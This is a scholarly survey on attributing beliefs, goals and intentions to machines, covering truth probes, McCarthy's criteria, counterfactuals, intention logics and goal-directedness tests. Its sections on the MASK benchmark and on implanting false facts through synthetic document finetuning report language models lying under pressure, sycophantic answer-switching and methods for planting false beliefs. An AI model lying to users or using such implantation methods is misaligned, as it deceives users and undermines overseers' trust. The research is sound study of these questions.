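These results are good evidence that ascribing beliefs to strong models is useful in McCarthy's sense. They are a weaker reply to someone who thinks usefulness isn't enough, since a simple formula for kidney risk, with a cutoff for each question, would also pass the medical part of the test. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their findings and still deny that the models believe anything. They tested only single decisions about yes-or-no matters, not long tasks in which a model has to act on many beliefs together.

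### Looking for truth inside the network

*Did you lie?* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of evidence about a model's beliefs: behavioural evidence, internal evidence from the network's activations, and what it calls instillation evidence, which comes from having put the belief there. It doesn't claim that any of the three is enough alone, since different beliefs can produce identical behaviour.

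Herrmann and Levinstein preferred internal evidence because they thought a model's behaviour provided too little evidence of its beliefs. Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a model can't collect its winnings and may not care about money. However, researchers can read and change any activation in the network, so they can train a probe to classify, from the activations alone, whether the model has just processed a true or false sentence.

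A probe that succeeds may still have found something other than belief, so Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: on subjects where we expect the model to be right, the representation should mostly mark true sentences as true. Otherwise it can't help explain why the model does so well.
- Coherence: if it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and it should treat two wordings of the same claim alike.
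- Uniformity: the same method of reading it should work for cities, numbers and job applicants.
- Use: the model should rely on the representation in producing its output. If researchers change the activations for "umbrellas keep people dry" from true to false, the model should give worse advice about what to take out in the rain.

The standards for ascribing beliefs to language models grew out of the failure of earlier methods. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that classified sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" as true or false with high accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the sentences contained no negations. When they added ones like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60, about what guessing would achieve. Some training on other negated sentences didn't solve the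 problem. A method by Collin Burns and colleagues, which looked for coherence instead of accuracy, was also fragile, because many other properties are as coherent as truth, such as being what most Westerners believe.

Later probes did better. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark looked for representations of truth that hold up when a statement is negated, and altered activations to see whether this changed which statements the model classified as true. They still found that the direction marking truth could differ between plain and negated sentences about cities, which counts against uniformity. By 2025, a probe trained on 200 general-knowledge questions could also work on other collections of simple statements. But simple statements of known fact are the easiest case. Probes are most valuable, and hardest to check, when nobody knows the answer or the model has an incentive to hide it.

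### Neutral questions and pressure

To distinguish a model's lies from its mistakes, researchers have to know what it believes. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a model's belief as the answer it gives to a factual question when it isn't under pressure to deceive, provided that its answers to related questions agree.

Their test has 1,500 examples, each built around a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent. The researchers ask the model about the proposition neutrally three times, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief. In a separate conversation they give it a reason to say something false, for instance while it drafts a press statement. Another language model determines which answer each reply commits the tested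 model to. A reply under pressure that contradicts the belief counts as a lie. When people checked 150 examples by hand, their verdicts matched the automatic ones 86.4 percent of the time.

Of the ten models whose rates the paper lists, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 26.6 percent of examples, and Grok 2 most often, in 63 percent. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60), a pattern that may hold for longer than the individual rates.

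MASK is nearly a direct test of McCarthy's fifth criterion, which requires a machine's assertions to be among its beliefs unless we ascribe to it a goal that involves lying. But Ren and colleagues wrote their scenarios so that a false statement would probably deceive someone, and didn't check separately whether the model intended to deceive. McCarthy would want a goal of lying to explain other things the model does. This difference matters most when a user asks for something false. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026), which uses MASK examples to test a method of training models out of deception, argues that writing disinformation on request is a question of harmlessness, not of honesty towards the user.

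*The MASK Benchmark* doesn't count evasive answers or examples without a belief as lies, so a model with no consistent beliefs would get a perfect score for honesty. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader proposed a score that leaves such examples out. The reply pointed to a score in an appendix that already excludes examples without a belief but keeps the evasions.

A model that changes its answer under pressure is not necessarily lying. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) describes a dataset in which a model first answers questions in science and mathematics. It then gets the same question from a user who prefers a different answer and claims expertise, for example a doctorate in mathematics from Berkeley. If the model switches, the new answer counts as a sycophantic lie. But under McCarthy's second criterion, beliefs should change when someone communicates new information,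 and a mathematician's opinion is information about mathematics. For this reason, Ren and colleagues avoided prompts that offer new evidence.

### Facts implanted by training

Researchers can also give a model a belief and test how widely it affects the model's behavior. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Some described plausible recent events, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others were absurd, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square.

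The researchers compared three methods. The simplest was to put the most convincing text they could find in the model's instructions. The second was to edit the weights that link a subject to a fact. The third was synthetic document finetuning. A language model wrote 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents that took the false fact for granted, and the researchers trained Llama on these and 40,000 ordinary web texts.

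Slocum and colleagues then measured what they call belief depth. One false fact they implanted was that cakes bake at 450°F, not 350°F. They tested its generality by asking the model for things that depend on it indirectly, such as code for a smart oven or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. They tested its robustness by telling the model that someone had trained it on something false, asking it to find errors in a text, or having another model argue with it for four turns. They also used probes to compare the implanted facts with genuine knowledge.

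Editing the weights worked poorly in every test. Instructions worked well on the indirect tasks, but the model often abandoned the false fact when challenged. Facts implanted by training on documents usually withstood challenges, and some of the trained models tried to persuade their opponent. In a further experiment with Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length, longer reasoning didn't consistently weaken the implanted facts. Absurd facts withstood challenges less well. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

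Ordinary truth probes were misleading here. They classified most of the false facts as true both after document training and when the facts appeared only in the instructions, although the model abandoned the latter when questioned. Slocum and colleagues therefore built a stricter probe. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and looked for any direction in its activations that would separate false from true. The probe identified most of the false facts, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The model may still have believed some of the facts the probe identified as false, since the probe seemed to respond partly to how normal a statement sounded.

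*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tries to combine the two methods that worked. It trains a model on documents that follow a marked list of facts, so that the model will believe whatever a later prompt puts in the list. This worked better than ordinary instructions, but the beliefs were weaker than those from full document training and did not hold up under repeated challenges.

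### A running list of beliefs

All these tests examine a few propositions that a researcher has chosen. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) sets a larger goal, which he calls thought logging. A thought logger would take facts about a system's algorithm, and perhaps its surroundings, and produce a list of the system's beliefs, desires and other propositional attitudes, updated over time. More advanced versions would also record the system's reasons for each attitude and the mechanism responsible for it. Chalmers presents this as a research program rather than an existing system.

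A thought logger that worked for every machine would implement the general first-order definition of belief that McCarthy thought impossible. He could have accepted a logger for one family of language models, since he asked only that an observer be able to criticize the result. Its builders would still need criteria for criticizing the log, because nobody has a correct list of a model's beliefs to compare it with.

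### McCarthy's criteria beside the tests

The table compares his seven criteria with the tests described here.

| Criterion | Tests | Do models meet it? | What these tests leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious consequences | Indirect tasks and estimates (Slocum and colleagues) | Mostly, for facts implanted by documents or instructions | Which consequences should count as obvious for a given model |
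| Reasonable change | Debates (Slocum and colleagues); repeated reasoning (Smolin and Wilder) | Unclear: beliefs shift during reasoning, and some false ones resist good arguments | Whether beliefs change as much as the evidence warrants |
| Consistency | Sixteen questions per case (Smolin and Wilder); repeated neutral questions (Ren and colleagues) | Strong models largely do, within a case; weak ones much less | Consistency between subjects |
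| Action that serves goals | Decisions with stated payoffs (Smolin and Wilder) | The strongest model comes close | Goals that the prompt doesn't supply |
| Assertions | Statements under pressure (Ren and colleagues) | Often not, in models from early 2025 | Whether a goal of deceiving explains the exceptions |
| Introspective beliefs | None | Not tested here | Everything; other experiments study it |
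| Economy | Adding a second hidden number (Smolin and Wilder) | One number per case is enough | The economy of a whole set of beliefs |

Herrmann and Levinstein's standards share two items with McCarthy's list, coherence and use. They add accuracy, which McCarthy didn't require, and uniformity, which concerns how easily we can read a representation. They leave open how beliefs should change over time.

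McCarthy's criteria apply to a complete set of beliefs and goals. The largest gap in the table is that none of the experiments specifies such a set for a language model. A model could pass each test on a different group of propositions even if no single set of beliefs would pass them all.

### When words, actions and activations disagree

Suppose a language model manages the stock of a hospital pharmacy. A nurse asks about the freezer in room 3, and the model replies that it is working. Over the next hour, the model has all the vaccines moved out of that freezer, as if the freezer were not working. A researcher runs a truth probe while the model processes the sentence "The freezer in room 3 is working", and the probe classifies the sentence as true.

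Under the MASK procedure, researchers would ask about the freezer several times in neutral conversations that contained the same sensor readings. If the model always answered that the freezer was working, they would conclude that it believed this and had been honest with the nurse. They would disregard what the model did with the vaccines, whereas Slocum and colleagues would take it as a sign that the belief is shallow, because the belief fails to guide a task that depends on it.

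Herrmann and Levinstein would ask whether the model uses what the probe has found. The researcher could alter the activations so that the sentence registers as false, then run the model again. If the model now tells the nurse that the freezer is broken but moves the vaccines as before, the representation affects what it says about the freezer but not what it does with the vaccines, and so meets the standard of use only in part. A thought logger would have to list something, and its entry would depend on which of these standards its builders had chosen.

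An interpretationist may see no conflict between what the model says and what it does. If the model is 90 percent confident that the freezer works, it can reasonably tell the nurse so and still move the vaccines, because losing them would be far worse than moving them. The researcher can check this by replacing the vaccines with ice packs, which matter much less. If the model leaves the ice packs in the freezer, a single degree of belief explains both its statement and its actions. If it moves the ice packs too, the interpreter has to look for another explanation, such as a belief that the freezer is failing and a wish to hide this from the nurse.

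On Shanahan's account, the network has no opinion about the freezer. The assistant is a character who says one thing and does another, and the text so far may not determine why. If the nurse asked why and the model generated its reply several times, each reply might give a different reason, just as a model playing twenty questions may reveal a different object each time its answer is regenerated.

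McCarthy's criteria favour judging by behaviour, as they did for the scheduler that consulted the wrong table and kept running Jones's jobs. Here a technician would first test whether the model also moves the ice packs, since a model that is only being careful has no fault to repair. If it did move them, she would look for the equivalent of the scheduler's wrong table, which might be an old maintenance notice, still in the conversation, saying that the freezer in room 3 was due to be switched off.

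## Intention, ability and free choice in logicist AI

Someone who knows what a machine believes may still want to know whether it acted intentionally and whether it could have acted differently. Suppose a household robot vacuums the hall and the noise wakes the dog. To decide whether the robot woke the dog deliberately, we might ask what would have happened if it had wanted something different. The answer is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened under other conditions. McCarthy thought that many counterfactuals have a definite meaning only within a simplified theory of the world.

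### Concepts that need a simplified theory

*Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* calls this kind of definition "definition relative to an approximate theory". It starts with a detailed theory T, in which the variable s stands for the state of the world, and a simpler theory T′ with its own variable s′. The simpler theory doesn't always apply, so McCarthy writes atp(s, T′) to say that it applies when the world is in state s. He writes corr(s, s′) to say that s′ is the simplified state corresponding to s. Whenever T′ applies, there is such a state:

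`∀s (atp(s, T′) → ∃s′ corr(s, s′))`

The theories must also agree about the quantities they share. If f is one of these in T, and f′ is its version in T′, then

`∀s ∀s′ (corr(s, s′) → f(s) = f′(s′))`

T′ may also contain quantities that correspond to nothing in T. Someone could perhaps define a counterpart in T, but the definition would often look arbitrary, because people have only ever used the concept within T′. McCarthy thought that deliberate action was like this, and that it "may seem to vanish if examined too closely". *Approximate theories* (1986), a short note, suggests that "it can" and "it believes" may also have precise definitions only in theories that approximate reality. *Approximate Objects and Approximate Theories* later added that approximate predicates can't have complete if-and-only-if definitions, although we can refine some of them by learning more.

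His numerical example shows why counterfactuals need such a theory. A theory describes part of the world by three quantities, x, y and z, which determine a fourth, u = f(x, y, z). Suppose that f(1, 1, 1) = 3 and f(2, 1, 1) = 5, and that x, y and z are currently all 1, so u is 3. Within the theory, "if x were 2, u would be 5" is true, because it means changing x and leaving y and z alone. We can do this because the theory's states form a Cartesian product, in which every combination of values is a possible state.

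Outside the theory, people can dispute the same sentence, even if u = f(x, y, z) is a law of nature, because the world has no given set of components that we can change one at a time. Someone might argue that if x were 2, y would be 3, and then u might not be 5.

### The ski instructors

A student falls while skiing. One instructor says the student wouldn't have fallen if he had bent his knees. Another says bending them wouldn't have helped, and that he should have put his weight on his downhill ski. They watch a film of the fall and agree that bending his knees would have prevented it.

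McCarthy explained the instructors' agreement by a theory of skiing that they share. *A Cartesian Product Theory of Counterfactuals* (McCarthy, 1983) describes the skier in this theory as a stick figure with joints and heavy limbs, on a hill of a certain shape, with bending the knees and shifting weight as inputs. The theory predicts what follows from each combination of inputs, but not what the student will do. The instructors can therefore change one input, keep the others as they were on the film, and work out whether the student falls. They can treat the answer as a fact about the student because generations of instructors' experience support the theory.

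Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis had proposed a different account, in which a counterfactual is true if its consequence holds in the possible world most like ours among those where its condition is true. McCarthy asked which world that would be. Perhaps the student's knees are stiff from a childhood car accident, which happened because a mosquito annoyed his father at the wheel. Without the accident he would have worried less, eaten more, and fallen anyway because he was too fat. McCarthy remarked that the instructors would need several beers before they considered the mosquito. *Counterfactuals and Approximate Theories* (1986) makes the practical complaint that the Stalnaker-Lewis account gives a program no way to find the closest world.

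Lewis's 1979 answer to examples like the mosquito was that the closest world usually shares our past until shortly before the event, then departs from it by a small violation of our laws of nature. The student would still have had the accident, but his knees would have bent. Gallow (2022) describes a problem with this answer in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*. If the laws are deterministic, standard theories must reject at least one of two plausible claims about what would have happened if you had chosen differently: that no law would have been broken, and that the universe would have started in the same way. Gallow offers an account that keeps both. The ski instructors don't have to choose between the claims, since their theory includes neither the causes of the student's decisions nor the start of the universe.

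McCarthy wanted robots to learn from counterfactuals. In *Useful Counterfactuals*, Costello and McCarthy give the example of telling a driver that if another car had come over the hill while he was passing, there would have been a head-on collision. A driver who believes this will pass more cautiously, although no collision took place.

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, reviewed Costello and McCarthy's paper and asked where the components come from. In his example, a captain orders a firing squad to shoot, and the prisoner dies. To find out whether the prisoner would have died if one rifleman had not fired, Pearl infers from the death that the captain gave the order. He then changes the mechanism that makes this rifleman obey, and predicts that the prisoner still dies because the other riflemen still obey. He argued that we must hold mechanisms fixed, such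 as the others' obedience, rather than arbitrary facts. If we listed the prisoner's death as a separate component, we could hold it fixed even with a single rifleman, and conclude that his shot made no difference. Costello and McCarthy replied that the two approaches had no major technical differences, but agreed that their theorem connecting the two didn't explain where components or mechanisms come from.

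### What a machine can do

McCarthy and Hayes had used a simplified theory in 1969 to define "can", before McCarthy had a general account of such theories. McCarthy (2000) revised their definition in a paper on free will for robots. The theory treats the world as a network of automata that send one another signals at each step. To find out what automaton p can do, we disconnect the lines that carry its signals and imagine putting any signals we like on them. Then p can bring about a condition π in situation s, written

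`can(p, π, s)`

if some sequence of signals on those lines would eventually make π true. It makes no difference which signals p will actually send.

The paper's example has three automata, here called A, B and C, which all start in state 0. At each step, B adds to its state the signal from A and twice the signal from C. A sends 2 in state 0 and 1 otherwise. C sends 0 in state 0, and it never leaves that state. After one step B is therefore in state 2, and since its state never decreases, it will never be in state 1. A can still put B in state 1, even though it won't, because sending 1 at the start would have done it. C can't, because A's first signal takes B past state 1 whatever C sends.

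According to this definition, what an automaton can do depends on its position in the network, not on what is inside it. This sounds wrong for people, and McCarthy answered that we can disconnect a person at different points. If we do it at the joints, he can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would carry him over. If we do it where nerve signals reach the muscles, he can't jump over a building but can ride a unicycle, even if he has never learned. We can also imagine an "organ of will" that makes decisions and passes them to the rest of the brain, which has all the knowledge. If we disconnect the person there, he can't dial the President's secret telephone number, because he doesn't know it. Even this disconnection doesn't capture the sense in which someone can't go without saying goodbye, because it would hurt a child's feelings. McCarthy thought we should not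 look for a single best notion of "can".

The definition also depends on how we divide the world into automata. McCarthy imagines a Martian who looks at a room full of people and treats all the heads as one automaton and all the bodies as another. A second Martian could object that each head interacts much more closely with its own body than with other heads, and will continue to after the people leave the room. McCarthy also argues, by counting automata, that very few can be split into two parts that exchange only a few kinds of signal, so one that can is very unlikely to have a second such split. He concludes that our usual division into people and things almost certainly has an objective, preferred status. But he counts all possible automata equally, as if someone had picked our world from them at random.

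### Deliberate and free actions

McCarthy wanted to call a machine's output a deliberate action if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. If a robot's wheel slips and the robot rolls into a vase, the vase would have fallen whatever the robot intended, so the robot did not break it deliberately.

McCarthy defines free action within a theory in which beings do what they believe will advance their goals, and a belief of the form "I should do X now" triggers each action. An action was free if changing this belief to "I shouldn't do X now" would have prevented it. The theory has to define what it means to change one belief and leave the others alone, but it doesn't have to describe the whole world in which the belief was different. McCarthy hoped this would separate the technical question of whether an action was free under such a theory from the controversial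 question of whether to accept the theory.

The definition gives an odd answer when someone acts under threat. A shopkeeper at gunpoint believes he should open the till, and if he had believed he shouldn't, he would have left it closed. By McCarthy's test he opens it freely, although most people would say the robber forced him. McCarthy's later work describes this case better, because there an agent's freedom depends on how many choices he has. The shopkeeper can no longer choose to keep both the money and his life.

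### Free will for robots

In that later work, McCarthy distinguished two aspects of free will. The external aspect is the set of results that an agent P can achieve in situation s:

`Poss(P, s) = {x | can(P, x, s)}`

The introspective aspect of free choice is what the agent knows about its set of choices. A chess program has many possible moves but knows very little about them as a set, so it can't notice, as a human player would, that its position is cramped and that it should try to get more choices. McCarthy was a compatibilist, meaning he thought an action could be free even if a deterministic process produced it. He pointed out that East Germany denied its citizens choices, not the kind of freedom that some philosophers look for in quantum mechanics.

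The paper's motto is "I can, but I won't", which McCarthy credits to Sarah McCarthy at age four. He comes close to expressing it in the situation calculus. If action a would lead to a better situation than action b, and the agent can reach that situation, then it won't do b:

`can(result(a, s), s) ∧ result(b, s) <good result(a, s) → ¬willDo(b, s)`

McCarthy (2002), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, divides a free decision into two stages. The agent first works out which actions are available and what each would lead to, using a theory that doesn't determine which one it will take. Then it compares the results and takes the action whose result it prefers. His example is greedy John, who can choose an action that leaves him with $2 million or another that leaves him with $1 million. The theory of consequences leaves both actions open. Adding John's preference for more money determines his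 choice, but he still has to compare the two results to make it.

McCarthy thought greedy John might be about the simplest case of free will. A frog that flicks out its tongue at a fly probably doesn't have free will, because it reacts without comparing consequences. A tic-tac-toe program that looks up each move in a table doesn't have it either, even if it plays exactly like a program that compares moves. McCarthy's seven criteria for belief didn't exclude Block's machine, which looked up every reply in a list, but his account of free will explicitly excludes such machines.

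Behaviour can provide evidence of how an animal decides. McCarthy proposed an experiment in which an ape moves a lever left or right to push a prize off a shelf. The prize bounces off six baffles and lands either with the ape or with a rival. The experimenter can set each baffle in two ways, which gives 64 arrangements. If an ape trained on 32 of them got the others right without further trial and error, McCarthy would conclude that it could predict the bounces. The apparatus would have to rule out shortcuts, such as a rule that depends only on the last baffle.

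### Why McCarthy did not define intention

McCarthy proposed formalizing intention as a predicate, intends(actor, action, state), governed by several axioms. Under one axiom, a machine would intend an action if it believed that it would perform the action and that it could do otherwise. McCarthy was "tempted" to define intention by these two beliefs, but he did not. He didn't write out the other axioms, but he mentioned the philosopher David Armstrong, who also required a commitment to carry out the action one way or another. McCarthy thought there might be good reasons to keep several versions of intention in the same formalism.

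McCarthy didn't explain his reluctance, but ordinary cases support it. A student can intend to finish an essay tonight while doubting that she will, so the beliefs aren't necessary for intention. They may not be sufficient either, which counts against the axiom he kept. A smoker who is trying to quit may expect to light a cigarette after dinner, and believe he could refrain, without intending to smoke.

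The axiom also gives the wrong result for the robot and the dog. The robot only means to clean the hall, but before it starts vacuuming, it believes that it will wake the dog and that it could let the dog sleep. The axiom therefore implies that it intends to wake the dog. McCarthy's test for deliberate action gives the same result, because without the intention to vacuum, the robot would have left the dog asleep.

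### Intention as a persistent goal

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, tried to solve this problem by making commitment part of the definition of intention. They drew on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of three roles that intentions play. An agent with an intention must work out how to achieve it, rules out conflicting intentions, and checks whether it has succeeded, trying again if it hasn't.

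Cohen and Levesque define an agent's goals by the possible worlds it chooses from those it believes possible. Its goals are whatever is true in all the chosen worlds. An agent x has a persistent goal p if it has the goal that p will be true later, believes that p is false now, and keeps the goal until it believes either that p is true or that p never will be:

`PGoal(x, p) = Goal(x, later p) ∧ Bel(x, ¬p) ∧ before(Bel(x, p) ∨ Bel(x, never p), ¬Goal(x, later p))`

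An agent with only such goals would be fanatical, since it could never drop a goal just because the reason for it had gone. A weaker version lets the agent drop a goal when it no longer believes that the reason for it holds. An agent intends an action when it has a persistent goal of having done it, having believed just beforehand that it was about to do it. The belief requirement excludes doing the action by accident.

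Suppose the robot's owner wants the hall clean because guests are coming. If the robot intends to clean the hall, it will clear a jammed brush and start again, and it won't agree to a job in the garden at the same time. It may stop when it believes that the hall is clean, that it will never be able to clean it, or that the guests have cancelled.

The robot expects the noise of its cleaning to wake the dog, so it wakes the dog in every world it chooses. Waking the dog is therefore one of its goals in Cohen and Levesque's sense, but need not be a persistent one. If the owner mentions that the dog is deaf, the robot no longer expects to wake it and drops that goal, although the dog is still asleep and the robot could wake it with a nudge. The robot still goes on cleaning. If it had intended to wake the dog, it would have looked for another way to do so.

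The weakness of this solution is that the definition of a persistent goal depends on what actually happens to the goal, not on what would happen in other circumstances. If the dog isn't deaf, nobody says that it is, and the noise wakes it, then the robot has kept the goal of waking the dog until it believed it had done so. This meets the definition, so the robot intended to wake the dog after all. To avoid this result, the definition would have to depend on whether the robot would have dropped the goal if it had come to believe that the dog was deaf. McCarthy's approximate theories were meant to handle this kind of counterfactual about a single belief.

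Munindar Singh criticized a different part of the theory in 1992. Cohen and Levesque assume that no agent pursues a goal forever. Suppose the robot has a persistent goal that the hall be clean, is never wrong when it believes the hall is clean, and never decides that cleaning it is impossible. The robot must drop the goal eventually, so it must at some point believe that the hall is clean. Since that belief is never wrong, the theory implies that the hall will be clean, whether or not the robot does anything to clean it.

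Philosophers still disagree about whether we intend the side effects of our actions. In *Contrastive Intentions*, Peet (2022) argues that we intend an action only in contrast to some alternative. If the robot must vacuum either the hall, which wakes the dog, or the landing, which wakes the baby, we may deny that it intends to wake the dog but still say that it intends to wake the dog rather than the baby. Cohen and Levesque's definition of intention does not include such an alternative.

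Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff (1991) developed belief-desire-intention logic, in which intention is a basic attitude and not a kind of goal. Each attitude has its own set of possible worlds, and each world is a tree that branches wherever the agent has a choice. The robot can therefore intend to vacuum without intending to wake the dog, even if it never stops believing that vacuuming will always wake the dog. The logic permits this combination but doesn't explain why the robot has one intention and not the other. Rao and Georgeff also distinguish agents by how easily they give up intentions. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also gives up when it believes success is no longer possible. An open-minded agent gives up when it no longer has the goal.

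### Machines open to moral judgment

None of these accounts covers when a machine deserves blame. McCarthy thought this would require a second-order definition like his definition of belief, with criteria for judging rules that classify actions as right or wrong. The theory would need at least one moral axiom that isn't a statement of physical fact, and given that axiom, moral judgments could be factual. It would also have to define statements such as "It believed the action would harm someone", and it might have to treat the machine as a member of some kind of society.

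In *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, McCarthy added that blaming people requires allowing for human peculiarities that robots needn't share. A court may acquit someone who killed under the delusion that his victim was a spy. The same excuse would apply to robots only if we programmed something like schizophrenia into them, and McCarthy saw no reason to do that except to imitate the human illness. He didn't know whether all praise or blame of robots would be artificial.

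McCarthy wrote in 1979 that no existing machine had the beliefs that moral judgment requires, and that a machine might become arbitrarily good at solving problems without them. He doubted that people should make machines that are open to moral judgment or could legitimately have rights, even once people are able to. He gave no further argument. A robot that works among people has to avoid hurting them, so its designers may need to give it beliefs about harm. If it also chooses by comparing consequences, as McCarthy said useful robots must, it will already have much of what moral judgment requires, which he hoped designers would leave out.

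## Goals and intentions ascribed to language models

The designer of McCarthy's robot could find out whether it meant to wake the dog by reading the goals she had stored in it. Nobody writes down a language model's goals in this way. Training gives the model tendencies and a prompt may give it a task, but researchers have to infer from its behaviour what it is pursuing, if anything. Several have tried to do this by calculation or experiment instead of guessing.

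### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's choice between stances into a calculation. An observer describes the same system in two ways. As a device, it follows a rule that fixes its response to each input. As an agent, it does whatever best serves some goal, apart from occasional mistakes. The observer doesn't know which rule or which goal is the right one, so she averages over all the rules she considers possible, and separately over all the goals. Each average gives a probability, M_device or M_agent, to the actions she has seen. If she began with no preference between the two descriptions, then

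`P(agent | actions) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)`

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which were its possible goals. A device could respond only to the cell in front of it and its own last move, which still allows about 280 trillion rules. The odds were about 940 to 1 that the triangle was an agent when it went straight to the magenta balloon, and more than 200 million to 1 that it was a device when it ran in circles for 25 steps. It counted as an agent even when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because reaching the balloon at all was hard.

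In another run, the triangle changed targets on the way. The agent description predicted its moves worse than the device description when the goal was fixed, but did far better when the goal could change. An observer who can change the goal whenever a prediction fails can explain any movement, so Orseau and colleagues assigned each change a low probability, which counted against the agent description. When the triangle moved at random, both descriptions predicted badly. The calculation still gave a 92 percent chance that the triangle was a device, because agent and device were the only options.

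Orseau and colleagues consider the thermostat a borderline case of an agent, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions of it. They consider the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a Go program, clearly an agent. The network can play well by reacting to the board without searching ahead, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description of it than a list of its weights. Being an agent in this sense therefore requires much less than having free will in McCarthy's sense, which requires comparing the consequences of possible actions, something the network doesn't do.

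As with AlphaGo's network, a language model's weights are much longer than a description such as "it is trying to answer the question". But its possible goals are harder to list than four balloons, and the probability that it is an agent is only as objective as the observer's choices about which agents and devices to allow and how to penalize them. If the devices include every possible computer program, some will plan towards goals, and an agent is then nearly as easy to describe as a device. Orseau and colleagues could restore the difference by penalizing slow programs. Almost everything might then look like an agent, because the time agents spend planning isn't penalized, so they suggested a heavier penalty for complicated goals.

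### Holding an outcome fixed

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a test for which results of its actions an agent intended. Under this test, an agent intended an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that other action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome.

Suppose the robot could stay on its charger instead of vacuuming. It intends to clean the hall, because staying put would be just as good as vacuuming if the hall were certain to end up clean anyway. It doesn't intend to wake the dog, because staying put would still leave the hall dirty even if the dog were certain to wake anyway. Unlike Cohen and Levesque's definition, this one gives that result even if nobody mentions that the dog is deaf.

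McCarthy's test for a deliberate action is also counterfactual, and he and Ward and colleagues agree that such tests need a simplified model in which we can change one thing and leave others alone. They also agree about accidents, such as the robot breaking the vase when its wheel slipped. Ward and colleagues wouldn't call this intended, because in the robot's own model of the world its decision didn't cause the vase to fall. But McCarthy has to know the intention already, because he asks whether the action would change if the intention did. Ward and colleagues can discover the intention by fixing the outcome and asking whether the choice would change. This is why they disagree about the dog, which the robot woke deliberately according to McCarthy's test.

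The law is sometimes consistent with McCarthy's view. For example, someone who blows up a plane for the insurance money indirectly intends the passengers' deaths, even if he would be glad to see them survive. Ward and colleagues say their definition covers only direct intent.

An agent may also have several reasons, none of them sufficient alone. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her taxes, and she would keep the money if she got only one of these benefits. The full definition therefore tests a set of outcomes Y together. Let π be the agent's plan, π′ an alternative and U the value of the result to the agent. The outcomes in Y are intended if

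`E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with Y fixed as π would have left it]`

and no smaller set passes the same test. Alice's donation also puts her on the charity's mailing list, but the inequality holds without the newsletter, so she doesn't intend to receive it. A further condition excludes luck. An app that recommends videos doesn't intend its user to "watch" by falling asleep with the screen on, since that would have happened whatever it recommended.

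Applying this definition requires knowing what the agent believes and values. Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version that doesn't require this knowledge. An experimenter fixes the outcome in the real environment and checks whether the agent changes its plan. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent acts optimally in every altered environment and prefers one plan to another only when it is strictly better. No real system fully meets these conditions, but they argue that GPT-4, a language model from 2023, comes close enough.

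A program trained to play the video game CoinRun shows how the test works. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put a coin directly in front of the program, it still ran to the end, so it had not been going there to get the coin. A second program, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when there was a coin in front of it.

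Ward and colleagues then tried GPT-4. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, it told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural test, it had intended the user to get medical help. In another conversation, GPT-4 was told to make a user say "banana". It stopped steering the conversation once the user had said the word, but went on if the user said "apple". When told that the user would say "banana" only after "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey", which fits the idea that an agent intends the means as well as the end. These demonstrations used single conversations and did not measure how often GPT-4 behaves this way.

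The test went wrong in one case, where a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive. GPT-4 translated them, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the extra sentence named the explosive, or that the sentence may have led GPT-4 to give more weight to avoiding harm.

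The same difficulty affects any experiment that fixes an outcome by adding a sentence to a prompt. In McCarthy's skiing example, the instructors' theory lets them suppose that the student's knees were bent and hold everything else fixed, but a sentence that guarantees an outcome also gives the model other information, such as what kind of user it is dealing with. An experimenter can reduce the problem by guaranteeing the outcome in several ways, including some that don't name the outcome, and by also testing sentences that mention the same subject without guaranteeing anything.

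### Effort and preference

A model that fails to reach a goal may not be pursuing it, or may be pursuing it badly. Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate effort from ability. They ask how fully a model uses the abilities it has when a task requires it to combine several of them. A simple calculation shows the idea. Suppose a model's separate skills should let it complete 80 jobs in 100, random choices would complete 20, and the model completes 65. On a scale from random choice to its own best, it scores

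`(65 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 0.75`

A weaker model that can complete only 50 jobs, and completes all 50, would score 1. Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks and found that most were not fully goal-directed. Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the finding may not hold for current models.

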